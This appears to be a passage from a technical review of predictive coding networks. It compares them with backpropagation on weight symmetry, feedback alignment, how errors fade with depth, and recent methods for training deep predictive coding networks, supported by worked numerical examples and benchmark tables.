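All these results assume tied weights, and the exact versions have further drawbacks. *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (Rosenbaum, 2022) examines the version with fixed predictions and a step size of 1, which computes backpropagation's weight changes exactly in L steps for a network with L layers. Each layer's error changes only once, when the signal from the label reaches it, and the remaining calculations have no effect. Removing them leaves the standard backpropagation algorithm, so Rosenbaum calls this version "backpropagation with extra steps". Any circuit that could run it could also run backpropagation directly, which undermines the claim that it is more biologically plausible.

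Rosenbaum also timed the methods on a five-layer network for MNIST and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 8 s | 58 s |
| Ordinary predictive coding, 20 steps | 31 s | loss kept growing |
| Fixed predictions, 20 steps | 29 s | 848 s |
| Fixed predictions, step size 1 | 13 s | 300 s |

On MNIST, ordinary predictive coding was about as accurate as backpropagation, although its weight changes were noticeably different. With more inference steps, its weight changes came close to those of backpropagation in the last two layers but not in the first two.

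Zahid, Guo and Fountas (2023), in *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation*, object that fixing the predictions removes the model's statistical meaning, because the activities no longer follow the gradient of the energy and are not guaranteed to settle at their most probable values. They show that the resulting equations are backpropagation's rule rewritten as a process that settles over time. Rosenbaum proved that with fixed predictions, the precisions of the hidden layers have no effect on learning.

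Updating every layer in parallel also doesn't make the method faster. The error from the label can cross only one layer per step, and Zahid and colleagues used this to prove that these versions take at least as long as backpropagation on the same problem. This limit might matter less in a brain or on special hardware, where settling happens physically and doesn't have to be simulated step by step.

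Zahid and colleagues also object to every classifier that predicts labels from images, because reversing the direction of prediction gives up the 1999 model's account of how causes produce an image. But networks that keep the original direction classify poorly. In their experience, these networks consistently fail to exceed 80% accuracy on MNIST, where Whittington and Bogacz's reversed network reached about 98%. They suspect the way the label enters the network, or the use of a single best estimate for each hidden activity, but they did not establish the cause. The reversed networks' good results are therefore weak evidence of how well the 1999 arrangement could learn to classify.

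The link with backpropagation also means that an error unit in an image classifier can respond strongly to something entirely expected, as well as to a mismatch. Rosenbaum gave a large classifier a picture of a triceratops with the correct label, which the network had already guessed. The errors were largest at the pixels showing the triceratops, the part of the picture that the label made most predictable, because those pixels had the most influence on the loss. When Rosenbaum labelled a picture of a carousel "bald eagle", the errors became much larger overall.

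### Moving the activities first

Song and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that the change in hidden units' activity before the weights change makes learning better. Earlier researchers had treated this change in activity as something to suppress. Song and colleagues call their principle "prospective configuration". The hidden units first move toward the activity they should have after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity more likely next time.

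In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. Suppose one hidden unit connects the sight of the river to both expectations, all the weights are 1 and the input is 1. The outputs for sound and smell are then both 1, while the targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

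| | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity used for learning | 1 | 0.67 |
| Errors for sound and smell | −1, 0 | −0.67, 0.33 |
| Change in weight from sight to hidden unit | −1 | −0.33 |
| Change in weight from hidden unit to sound | −1 | −0.44 |
| Change in weight from hidden unit to smell | 0 | 0.22 |

Backpropagation weakens the shared connection from sight to the hidden unit, which also reduces the expectation of salmon. For a small learning rate, the smell output falls half as much as the sound output. In predictive coding, the drop in hidden activity creates a positive error for smell before any weight changes. The weight from the hidden unit to smell then increases and makes up for most of the weakening of the shared connection, so the smell output falls only a seventh as much as the sound output.

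Song and colleagues compared predictive coding with backpropagation, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Predictive coding learned faster in a 15-layer image classifier and did better when the weights changed after every example. It also forgot less when training alternated between two sets of clothing categories, and adapted faster when the meanings of some output units changed during training. The advantage extended to convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and to three standard reinforcement learning problems.

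They also modelled experiments with people. In one, participants moved a stick toward a target while a force pushed it off course, one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. After a period without any force, some participants felt the push previously paired with blue, but on a red background. This changed how they compensated on later blue trials.

A small predictive coding network reproduced the result because the push reactivated the hidden unit representing the blue context, which allowed the weights from that unit to change. The same network trained with backpropagation did not reproduce it, because the unit stayed inactive without a blue background and its outgoing weights did not change.

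In another experiment, participants chose between two options, one of which was more likely to bring a reward. The two options occasionally swapped places. When participants received no reward and then switched options, a brain signal related to expected reward went up, as if the failure of one option had raised the value of the other. Predictive coding also reproduced this pattern, but backpropagation did not.

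The human results support the idea that the brain works out which situation it is in before it learns, but they are weaker evidence for predictive coding networks in particular. More abstract Bayesian models had already explained the same data, and Song and colleagues found prospective configuration in other networks that minimise an energy. The main simulations used tiny networks whose hidden units matched the structure of each task, although larger general-purpose networks also reproduced the stick experiment.

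### Learning more from each example

In *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026) worked out mathematically why predictive coding interferes less with what a network already knows. They measured "target alignment", the cosine of the angle between the output error and the change in output after a weight update. A value of 1 means the output moves straight toward the target. In the river example, backpropagation scores 0.89 and predictive coding scores 0.99.

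In a linear network, each layer's weight update changes the output by the output error multiplied by a matrix, which is the product of all the later weights times its own transpose. If those weights amplify some directions more than others, they turn the change in output away from the target. Backpropagation adds up these distorted changes from every layer. Predictive coding first multiplies the output error by the inverse of a matrix S, which generalizes s to several outputs. Because S is the sum of the same matrices that cause the distortions, the distortions largely cancel.

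They cancel completely if every layer's input activity contributes equally. In the river example, the input stays at 1 while the hidden unit drops to 0.67, so the smell output still falls slightly. Raising the second layer's learning rate by half corrects this imbalance, and a small update then changes only the sound output. Oliviers and colleagues proved that a linear network learning from one example can always achieve perfect alignment with suitable learning rates for each layer.

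They expected the largest advantage in deep, narrow or previously trained networks, because later weights distort the error most there. In random linear networks, predictive coding was almost perfectly aligned when the initial weights kept the size of the activity constant from layer to layer. With the default weights of the machine-learning library PyTorch, it still did better than backpropagation, but its alignment got worse with depth. Predictive coding also needed fewer examples over full training runs of linear networks with 20 units per layer, and tests on three sets of photographs gave similar results. Needing fewer examples doesn't necessarily reduce computation, because the network has to settle on each one.

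This advantage depends on the difference between S and the identity matrix, which Innocenti and colleagues made disappear. As S approaches the identity, predictive coding's weight changes approach backpropagation's, including their interference. A network therefore can't closely match backpropagation and also learn much more from each example.

Innocenti and colleagues suggest that the brain is wide relative to its depth, with 5,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and six cortical layers. The levels of a predictive coding hierarchy correspond to areas such as V1 and V2, not to those six layers, but the number of visual areas in sequence is also small compared with thousands of synapses. If cortical weights also scale as the theory requires, hidden activity would barely change before learning. Predictive coding could then explain how cortex approximates backpropagation, but it would no longer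 explain why a push on a red background changed what people did on a blue one.

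## Training experiments: networks without tied weights

Every network in the comparisons with backpropagation had tied weights. A network without them can learn its error weights separately, leave them random, or use different wiring. All three approaches work on small image benchmarks, but random error weights fail on harder images, and the most accurate recent predictive coding networks still have tied weights.

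The symmetric predictive estimator was an early predictive coding network with untied weights. In *Biologically Plausible Neural Learning using Symmetric Predictive Estimators*, Xu gave the forward and backward connections separate weights, each learned from information available at its own connection. Xu analysed the circuit's stability, built one version with continuous activities and another with spiking neurons, and trained it on nonlinear functions and a supervised task. Xu showed that a network could learn both sets of weights without copying either. Later experiments measured how much learning the weights separately reduces accuracy.

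### Learned and random weights on small images

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Relaxing the Constraints on Predictive Coding Models*, trained classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The networks had layers of 784, 300, 100 and 10 units, and predictions ran from image to label. The error weights were separate from the prediction weights and started at random values. After 100 inference steps, each error weight changed by the same product of error and activity as the corresponding prediction weight. The accuracy curves were almost identical to those of tied networks, both with tanh and with ReLU, a function that sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

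As published, this is the Kolen–Pollack rule without weight decay, so W − Uᵀ keeps its random starting value and the error weights never become the transpose of the prediction weights. Either learning adds enough to both matrices to outweigh this initial difference, or the network can learn well with partly random error weights.

Alonso and Neftci tested both possibilities in networks of 784, 300, 300 and 10 units. One version used the Kolen–Pollack rule with decay, and another kept its error weights fixed at random values. The table gives accuracy on test images, averaged over three runs.

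| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 98.1% | 89.3% |
| Predictive coding, tied weights | 98.0% | 89.1% |
| Predictive coding, Kolen–Pollack weights | 98.1% | 88.4% |
| Predictive coding, fixed random weights | 97.9% | 88.8% |

On Fashion-MNIST the random weights even came out slightly ahead of the learned ones, though the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

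Random error weights can work because the prediction weights adapt to them, an effect known as feedback alignment. Suppose a chain has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with an input of 1, a target of 2 and an error weight fixed at 1. The prediction weight into the hidden unit starts at 0, and the one into the output starts at −0.5, opposite in sign to the error weight. The hidden activity settles at 4, which leaves an error of 4 at both the hidden unit and the output. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises the first prediction weight to 0.4 and the second to 1.1. The second now has the same sign as the error weight, and further updates bring the output to the target.

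In an ordinary network, random error weights affect only learning, but in predictive coding they can also disrupt inference. If the second weight had started at −1.5, the hidden activity would have grown without limit. Alonso and Neftci's short inference phases left little time for such growth, with 20 steps of size 0.1 on MNIST and only 7 steps of size 0.025 on Fashion-MNIST.

The gap between random weights and backpropagation on MNIST is 20 images out of 10,000. A benchmark this easy can reveal a rule that fails outright and show that an untied network trains without diverging, but it can't show whether learned error weights carry better information than random ones. Some of the accuracy may not depend on error weights, since the output layer learns directly from its own error.

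Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, acknowledged this problem. The thesis cites experiments by Bartunov and colleagues, who found that many biologically motivated learning methods did well on MNIST but generally poorly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Random weights on harder images

In *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks*, Shen and Li (2026) ran a harder test by training VGG-5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10's colour photographs. Every network in the table except the one in the last row used predictive coding with the same training recipe.

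| How errors travel back | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Fixed random weights | 27.4% |
| Transposed weights, no activation derivatives | 81.6% |
| Transposed weights and derivatives | 88.3% |
| Exact derivatives from standard software | 89.0% |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 88.0% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the network with random weights learned something, but its accuracy was about 60 points lower than the tied version's. A gap this large had not appeared on MNIST, where the results were near-perfect.

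Shen and Li argue that earlier methods with separate feedback weights failed because they left out the activation derivatives and the gains that normalisation layers apply. In their own results, though, the weights seem to matter far more. Adding the derivatives to the transposed weights improves performance by less than 7 points, while replacing random weights with transposed ones improves it by 54, even without the derivatives.

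In the title of Shen and Li's paper, "locally" means that each layer can work out the correction from its own weights, derivatives and gains, without software that differentiates the whole network. It doesn't mean that the network learns its error weights, and Shen and Li list weight symmetry among their assumptions. With symmetric weights, their method reached 61.1% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, compared with 59.2% for backpropagation in the same 18-layer architecture, in a single run of each. They leave combining their method with learned error weights as an open problem.

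The Kolen–Pollack rule is a promising way to train predictive coding networks without tied weights. Akrout and colleagues used it in ordinary deep networks in 2019 and came close to backpropagation's performance on ImageNet. A predictive coding network would have an extra difficulty early in training, when its mismatched weights could disturb inference.

Even if these networks succeeded on ImageNet, they would still differ from cortex. A convolutional filter uses exactly the same weights at every position in the image, whereas neurons at different positions in the visual field have separate synapses and can't share weights in this way. A convolutional network with learned error weights would no longer need to copy weights between the forward and backward directions, but it would still need to copy them across positions within each layer.

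### Derivatives and paired units

Millidge and colleagues removed two other features of the equations that look hard to build from neurons. One was the activation derivative, which multiplies each error on its way back. Leaving it out made little difference on MNIST and slightly reduced the accuracy of tanh networks on Fashion-MNIST.

Millidge suggests that leaving out the derivatives works because ReLU has a slope of 1 wherever a unit is active, and tanh has a slope close to 1 for small inputs. If most units stay in those ranges, the missing derivatives are close to 1. In Shen and Li's larger network, however, leaving them out reduced performance by 6.6 points, or by 3.1 points when the network had normalisation layers. This may be because errors pass through more layers in that network, and each missing derivative adds to the distortion.

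The other feature was the one-to-one pairing of value and error units. Millidge and colleagues doubted that a brain could build and maintain this pairing, so they instead connected every value unit to every error unit in the layer. With fixed random connections, learning failed. When those connections also learned from the activities at their two ends, accuracy returned to normal with ReLU and stayed slightly lower with tanh. In a small network, random error weights are therefore harmless, but random connections from value to error units prevent learning because they change what counts as an error rather than just misdirecting the correction.

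According to the paper's abstract, these features can be removed "without noticeable harm". This is roughly true when only one is removed. With all three changes together, the tanh networks did slightly worse than standard ones, and the ReLU networks became unstable. In his thesis, Millidge describes the ReLU results as a catastrophic decline to almost random performance, with no known cause.

Other combinations did better. Alonso and Neftci used random error weights in a network with non-negative activities and errors computed by dividing activities by predictions. The network still reached 97.8% on MNIST and 88.4% on Fashion-MNIST.

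### Changing the energy so that no tie arises

In *Constrained Predictive Coding as a Biologically Plausible Model of the Cortical Hierarchy*, Golkar, Tesileanu and colleagues (2022) changed the energy itself so that its gradient no longer required the same weights in both directions.

In a linear network with predictions running from input to label, a layer with activities z predicts the next layer, z′, as Uz. The squared error multiplies out to

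```
|z′ − Uz|²  =  |z′|²  −  2 z′ᵀUz  +  zᵀUᵀUz
```

The middle term sends z′ back to the earlier layer through Uᵀ and sends z forward through U. Golkar and colleagues separated the two directions by giving each pair of layers two matrices. They split the energy into overlapping problems, one for each hidden layer. In each problem only that layer's activities can change, so one matrix only carries signals forward and the other only carries them back.

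The last term contains the lateral matrix, M = UᵀU, so inhibition within the layer would still have to match the weights between layers. To remove this term, Golkar and colleagues limited the hidden activities so that their mean square over many inputs could not exceed 1 in any direction. The average of zᵀUᵀUz then can't exceed the sum of the squared weights, which doesn't depend on the activities. Replacing the term with this sum gives an upper bound on the energy, and the network minimises this bound.

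In the resulting circuit, areas exchange activities instead of errors, and inhibitory cells within each area enforce the limit. A neuron's apical dendrite receives input from the next area and subtracts the inhibition from it. The difference acts as an error signal and trains the synapses closer to the cell body. The circuit resembles the dendritic model of Mikulasch and colleagues, which also has no separate error units.

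Golkar and colleagues tested a linear network on MNIST with hidden layers of 50 and 5 units. It reached almost as low a predictive coding loss as an ordinary network, though it learned more slowly, and its forward and backward weights remained different. Their main comparison used this loss, so it can't be compared with the classification accuracies above. The derivation also covers only linear networks, where adding layers doesn't expand the range of functions the network can compute.

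Within each area, the connections from the main neurons to the inhibitory cells must still match those coming back. Golkar and colleagues consider this a much weaker requirement than matching weights between distant areas, and they think a shared Hebbian rule can approximately meet it.

### Direct connections from the output

In an ordinary predictive coding classifier, the error from the label crosses one layer per inference step and shrinks along the way. In *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment*, Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) added learned feedback connections from the output directly to every hidden layer, so that the whole network could start learning at once.

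For each training image, the network makes an ordinary forward pass, and the difference between its output and the label gives an output error. The direct connections carry this error to all the hidden layers, and every layer immediately changes its prediction weights. The hidden activities no longer match the new predictions, so errors appear throughout the network. One inference step adjusts the activities, and the prediction weights then change again in response to the local errors. Finally, each direct connection changes by the product of the output error and the activity of the hidden unit it reaches.

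The steps are easier to follow in a linear chain with two hidden units. The input is 1, the target is 2, and all prediction and direct weights start at 1. The learning rate and the inference step size are both 0.1.

| Stage | Prediction weights | Hidden activities | Errors (hidden, hidden, output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, then label | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| First weight update | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 1, 1 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 |
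| One inference step | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.999, 1.109 | −0.101, 0.010, 0.780 |
| Second weight update | 1.090, 1.101, 1.187 | | |

After a single inference step in ordinary predictive coding, the first hidden unit would still have no error and the first weight would not change. Here the first weight immediately rises to 1.1. The second update then reverses about a tenth of that increase, because the hidden activity has not yet adjusted to the new weight. Casnici and colleagues interpret the predictive coding stage as a form of regularisation that restrains the rough first update.

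The direct weights follow the Kolen–Pollack rule, but only those to the last hidden layer can become a transpose of the prediction weights. A direct connection to an earlier layer replaces several layers of weights. Suppose a chain has weights of 3 and then 2 between a hidden unit and the output. Backpropagation would multiply the output error by 3 × 2 = 6, but Casnici and colleagues' analysis implies that the direct weight approaches 3/2. The resulting error signal has the right sign but the wrong size, and with many units it can also point in the wrong direction. The two methods agree when the later weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning they rotate activity patterns without stretching them.

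Casnici and colleagues tested the method on convolutional networks with seven and nine layers. They took the results for tied predictive coding, centre nudging and backpropagation from an earlier benchmark of the same architectures. Centre nudging is a variant of predictive coding that pushes the output slightly toward or away from the label instead of fixing it to the label.

| Network and images | Tied predictive coding | Centre nudging | With direct connections | Backpropagation |
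|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-7, CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 88.4% | 82.4% | 89.9% |
| VGG-7, CIFAR-100 | 37.5% | 64.8% | 50.4% | 65.4% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 87.2% | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-100 | 39.6% | 58.9% | 53.8% | 65.5% |
| VGG-9, Tiny ImageNet | 21.8% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 45.5% |

The direct connections helped most on the harder image sets, though the network still scored more than 10 points below backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet. They also cut the training time of the convolutional networks by about 64% on average compared with ordinary predictive coding. One pass through Tiny ImageNet took 54 seconds, compared with 158 for ordinary predictive coding and 38 for backpropagation. Training was faster because it used one inference step, whereas Casnici and colleagues gave ordinary predictive coding as many steps as the network had layers.

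The direct connections do not remove the tie between forward and backward weights, because the inference step still multiplies each layer's errors by the transpose of the prediction weights, as in the 1999 model. In the chain above, the second hidden unit receives the output error multiplied by 1.1, which is the prediction weight. A brain using this method would therefore need the direct connections as well as the matched weights. Fayyazi and colleagues built the direct weights of their simplified version from products of the transposed weights along the path, and trained it only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

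Casnici and colleagues tested a network with no transposed weights, which uses the learned direct connections without predictive coding. With VGG-7 it reached 78.0% on CIFAR-10 and 37.0% on CIFAR-100, not far below tied predictive coding. Learned feedback can therefore train a convolutional network on colour photographs without copying weights between the two directions. But this network has no inference phase, the part of predictive coding that mismatched weights can destabilise.

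## Training experiments: how deep these networks can go

The inference phase also limits how deep a predictive coding network can be, even when its error weights exactly match its prediction weights. The label's influence has to pass through every layer from output to input, and in a simulation it shrinks at each one. Researchers have found several ways around this since 2025, but most give up some of the locality that made these networks attractive.

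### How the error fades

Simulations usually begin with a forward pass, so the errors in the hidden layers are all zero when the label is added. The output error then moves back one layer per inference step.

Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2026) point out in *ePC* that each of these moves multiplies the signal by the step size. The step size has to stay below 1 for stability, and is commonly between 0.01 and 0.1. With a step of 0.1, the first correction to reach a layer ten steps from the output is about ten billion times weaker than the output error. If that layer's activity is near 1, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correction away. Goemaere and colleagues saw the signal stall repeatedly in a 20-layer network, with longer delays at layers closer to the input.

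In a linear chain with three hidden units, an input of 1, a target of 2 and all weights equal to 1, the error takes three steps to reach the first hidden unit. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the last hidden unit by 0.1, the second moves the middle one by 0.01, and the third moves the first one by 0.001. If the chain settled fully, all three hidden errors would be 0.25, so stopping after three steps would change the first weight by only 0.4% of the amount that full settling would.

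Layers that the error signal never reaches keep their random starting weights, so they apply a fixed random transformation to their input. Goemaere and colleagues also suspect that only difficult or mislabelled images produce output errors large enough to reach the layers far from the output, in which case different layers would effectively train on different images.

Giving the network longer to settle doesn't always help. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, distinguish two ways the error fades as it travels back through the layers. The first occurs during inference and is specific to predictive coding. The second remains after the network has settled. If the transposed weights halve the error at every layer, the error ten layers back is about a thousandth of the error at the output. Ordinary deep networks trained with backpropagation have this second problem too, and engineers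 control it by choosing the initial weights carefully.

### The 2025 benchmark

Most recent work starts from *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks Made Simple*, which Luca Pinchetti and colleagues published in 2025 with a fast software library. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (Seely and Gould, 2026), the benchmark showed that predictive coding matches backpropagation on small and medium image-classification tasks but falls well behind in deeper networks. The deeper predictive coding networks often did worse than the shallower ones, even though extra layers usually improve results with backpropagation.

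The decline starts early, at roughly seven layers according to Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*. When they reran the benchmark's code on a five-layer convolutional network, standard predictive coding reached 86.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the benchmark's own results, which Casnici and colleagues used for comparison, its accuracy fell to 75.3% with nine layers, while backpropagation stayed at about 90%.

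Performance fell much less with centre nudging, by about one point between five layers and nine. So part of the larger decline came from fixing the output to the label, as most earlier studies had done.

Tiny ImageNet was the benchmark's hardest image set. The benchmark's best result on it was 41.2%, according to *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026).

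### Rescaled weights and skip connections

μPC, a method that Innocenti, Achour and Buckley published in 2025, changes the scale of the weights. Its scaling factors depend on the network's depth and keep activities from growing or shrinking as they pass through many layers. With skip connections, which let activity bypass layers, it trained fully connected networks of up to 128 layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It costs little in locality, because the designer can fix the scaling factors before training.

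It is doubtful that all those layers learn anything. Mohammadi and Ororbia found that errors in a 64-layer μPC network took thousands of inference steps to reach the early layers. They argue that the skip connections carry a copy of the input almost directly to the last layers, which can then classify it while the layers in between hardly change. This is easy on MNIST, where a shallow network already does well.

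*A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (Li, 2026) gives some support to this suspicion. In a 20-layer network with ordinary weight scaling, standard predictive coding made non-trivial updates to only 4 layers. μPC-style scaling raised this to 5 and improved CIFAR-10 accuracy from 41.7% to 48.8%. Most of a deep network's layers can therefore remain almost untrained even when the scaling improves accuracy.

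### Solving for the errors

Goemaere and colleagues' own remedy, ePC, keeps the energy and changes which variables inference adjusts. Standard inference moves the activities and computes the errors from them. ePC moves the errors and computes the activities from them, by running a forward pass and adding each layer's error to its prediction:

```
x_l = prediction from layer l−1  +  e_l
```

In the three-unit chain, the output is then 1 + e₁ + e₂ + e₃. Every error affects the output directly, so all three can respond at the first step. The table gives the errors of the first, middle and last hidden units, with a step size of 0.1 for both methods.

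| Step | Adjusting activities | Adjusting errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.01, 0.17 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.001, 0.025, 0.219 | 0.196, 0.196, 0.196 |
| Settled | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

Goemaere and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same resting points and therefore produce the same weight changes once they settle. In deep networks, ePC settled up to a thousand times faster. On architectures and image sets like those of the 2025 benchmark, it performed about as well as backpropagation, including in the deeper networks where the standard method struggled. This suggests that those networks failed because inference stopped too soon, and that the learning rule works at these depths.

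ePC gives up locality because it runs backpropagation through the whole network at every inference step to find how each error affects the output. Goemaere and colleagues accept this and present ePC as a simulation tool that engineers could not build directly as a physical circuit. Its accuracy therefore shows what a local network would learn if it settled, but not whether it can settle in time.

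They blame digital simulation for the fading and expect brains or analog chips to handle local interactions efficiently.

 

A physical circuit has no step size, so it avoids the repeated multiplication, but errors still spread from neighbour to neighbour. In a linear chain of ten hidden units whose weights are all 1, the slowest part of the settling takes about 12 times as long as a single unit's response. With a hundred hidden units, it takes about 1,030 times as long. Visual cortex has only a few areas in sequence, so this delay matters much more for very deep artificial networks than for the brain.

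### Amplifying and accumulating errors

Other methods keep the activities as the variables and strengthen the error as it travels backward through the network. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (ICML 2026), Qi and colleagues give the errors larger precisions during inference. According to Mohammadi and Ororbia, the method also keeps activities in range with frozen batch normalisation, which rescales them using fixed statistics. Kerjan and colleagues add that it varies the step size during inference and uses a substitute objective for the weight changes.

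With these changes, an 18-layer network with skip connections reached 92.5% on CIFAR-10 and 70.9% on CIFAR-100. The method also raised the best predictive coding result on Tiny ImageNet from the benchmark's 41.2% to 55.3%. A layer can apply its own precision locally, but a step size that varies on a schedule needs some shared timing signal. Salvatori and Forasassi, two of the paper's authors, later wrote that this approach eases the symptom of the uneven errors without removing the cause.

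They say the same of Meta-PCN, which Ha and colleagues published in 2026. At rest, each layer's error would equal the error passed back to it. Meta-PCN measures the difference between the two and reduces a simplified version of that difference instead of the energy. The difference is an error about errors, hence the name "meta-prediction error". Ha and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet this way. The simplification relies on the fixed predictions that Zahid and colleagues criticised.

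Seely and Gould's method, PC-ALM, gives each layer a second set of variables called multipliers, which keep a running total of the layer's errors. While an activity stays above its prediction, its multiplier grows and pushes the activity back down. The multiplier also adds to the signal sent to the previous layer, so a small but persistent error builds up instead of fading.

In the earlier chain with one hidden unit, ordinary inference leaves an error of 0.5. Under PC-ALM, the hidden unit's activity first rises and then returns to its forward-pass value of 1, while the multiplier settles at 1. Both weights then change in proportion to 1, exactly as in backpropagation. Seely and Gould proved that the weight changes match those of backpropagation for linear networks in general.

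PC-ALM matched backpropagation on Fashion-MNIST in nonlinear networks of up to 128 layers, using two inference steps per layer. It did so even in deep, narrow networks, where ordinary predictive coding does worst. Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026) write in *SpatialPC* that PC-ALM has trained residual networks of 1,000 layers.

PC-ALM preserves locality better than ePC because each layer communicates only with its neighbours. However, it still uses the transposed weights and needs an extra variable for every hidden unit. Because the activities return to their forward-pass values, the network also loses the prospective configuration that Song and colleagues credited with reducing interference. Seely and Gould suggest letting the multipliers leak as a compromise.

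### Better starting points and a different order

A network that starts closer to its resting point needs fewer inference steps. In *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization*, Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of setting the initial activities in a five-layer network on Fashion-MNIST: random values, zeros, values left over from the previous images, and a forward pass. Only the forward pass worked with few inference steps, but after 100 steps all four gave similar accuracy.

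The forward pass still puts all the error at the output, so the error needs at least one step per layer to spread through the network. Pinchetti and colleagues instead average the settled activities for each class in the previous batch of images and use these averages as starting values for new images of that class. A new picture of a shoe then starts from the average settled state for shoes, with errors already spread through the network. They found it best to use a forward pass for the early layers and class averages for the later ones.

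They measure training time by the number of matrix multiplications that must happen one after another, assuming that all layers update in parallel. A five-layer network needs 9 with backpropagation and 50 with predictive coding at the usual five steps per layer. By this measure, the new starting values made training up to five times faster than standard predictive coding, though ordinary graphics processors don't fully use the parallelism the measure assumes.

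Each layer computes its averages from its own activities, but it needs the image's label before inference begins. The method therefore gives each of these layers information that was supposed to reach it through the errors.

Li divides the 20-layer networks, which have 500 units per layer, into four blocks of five layers and changes the order in which inference adjusts the activities. Inference first adjusts the activities at the boundaries between blocks, treating each block as a single large layer, and then adjusts those inside the blocks. The error has to cross only a few boundaries to reach the early layers, and all 20 layers receive useful updates.

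| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary scaling | CIFAR-10, μ scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| Boundaries first | 51.4% | 53.7% |
| Backpropagation | 51.0% | 53.9% |

All these accuracies are low because the networks are fully connected and trained for only five passes through the images. In the first stage, a boundary's prediction runs through five layers, so correcting it requires derivatives through all five. This stage is therefore not local to single layers, although Li describes the method as fully local. The benefit shrank as the networks got deeper, which Li takes as a sign that the signal still propagates poorly.

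### Shorter routes for the error

Mohammadi and Ororbia's error highways are extra feedback connections that run from the output straight to selected hidden layers. They deliver the current output error at every inference step, with a strength that doesn't depend on depth. In the three-unit chain, a highway of strength 0.5 to the first hidden unit would move that unit by 0.05 at the first step. Without the highway, the unit doesn't move until the third step, and then by only 0.001. The direct connections of Casnici and colleagues act only once, in a weight update before inference.

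Mohammadi and Ororbia used highways to train fully connected networks of up to 128 layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and accuracy held steady as depth increased. They left out forward skip connections, so the input could reach the output only by passing through every layer. When they set the strength of the highways to zero, accuracy fell to chance. These results are better evidence than μPC's that the middle layers contribute, though the image sets are just as easy.

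The weight updates remain local, but the activities now depend on a signal from the far end of the network. The highways also add a term to the energy, so the network generally settles at different values from those of an ordinary predictive coding network.

SpatialPC shortens the error signal's route by rearranging the network. Prada and colleagues wind a chain of 256 groups of units back and forth across a 16-by-16 grid, then connect some groups that are adjacent on the grid but far apart along the chain. The longest path through the network has 255 connections, yet no group is more than 18 connections from the output. They also proved that, for any learning method in which signals travel a fixed distance per round, the number of rounds the error signal needs to reach every unit on a flat sheet of N units grows at least in proportion to the square root of N.

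After 20 passes through the training images, SpatialPC reached 97.6% accuracy on MNIST and 88.1% on Fashion-MNIST, matching a 128-layer network trained by backpropagation. Prada and colleagues also compared several methods after a single pass. The other methods in their table used 128-layer chains.

| Method | MNIST, 8 units per layer | MNIST, 128 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 38.8% | 93.4% |
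| Standard predictive coding | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| μPC | 18.7% | 84.1% |
| PC-ALM | 37.9% | 92.3% |
| SpatialPC | 83.0% | 92.7% |

SpatialPC's large lead in narrow networks isn't a fair measure of its learning rule, because it used batches half the size, and so made twice as many weight updates, and its shortcuts make the network easier to train. The trained network ran for 32 rounds, so the input could affect the output only along paths of at most 31 connections, and the network doesn't really compute in 255 steps.

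SpatialPC has only short connections, but Prada and colleagues state that it is not a predictive coding network of the usual kind. It has no inference phase, and the label never changes the activities. A separate set of variables carries the error backward through the 32 rounds, which amounts to backpropagation over local connections. The results show that a good layout can shorten the path the error travels, but not how well ordinary inference would work on the same grid.

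### Predictions in both directions

Zahid and colleagues found that networks that predict images from labels classify poorly. Networks that predict labels from images can't generate images well. Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz combined the two kinds of prediction in *Bidirectional Predictive Coding* (2026). Each hidden layer receives predictions from the layers above and below through separate weights, and its activity settles where the weighted sum of both kinds of squared error is smallest. The network can infer a label from a fixed image or generate an image from a fixed label.

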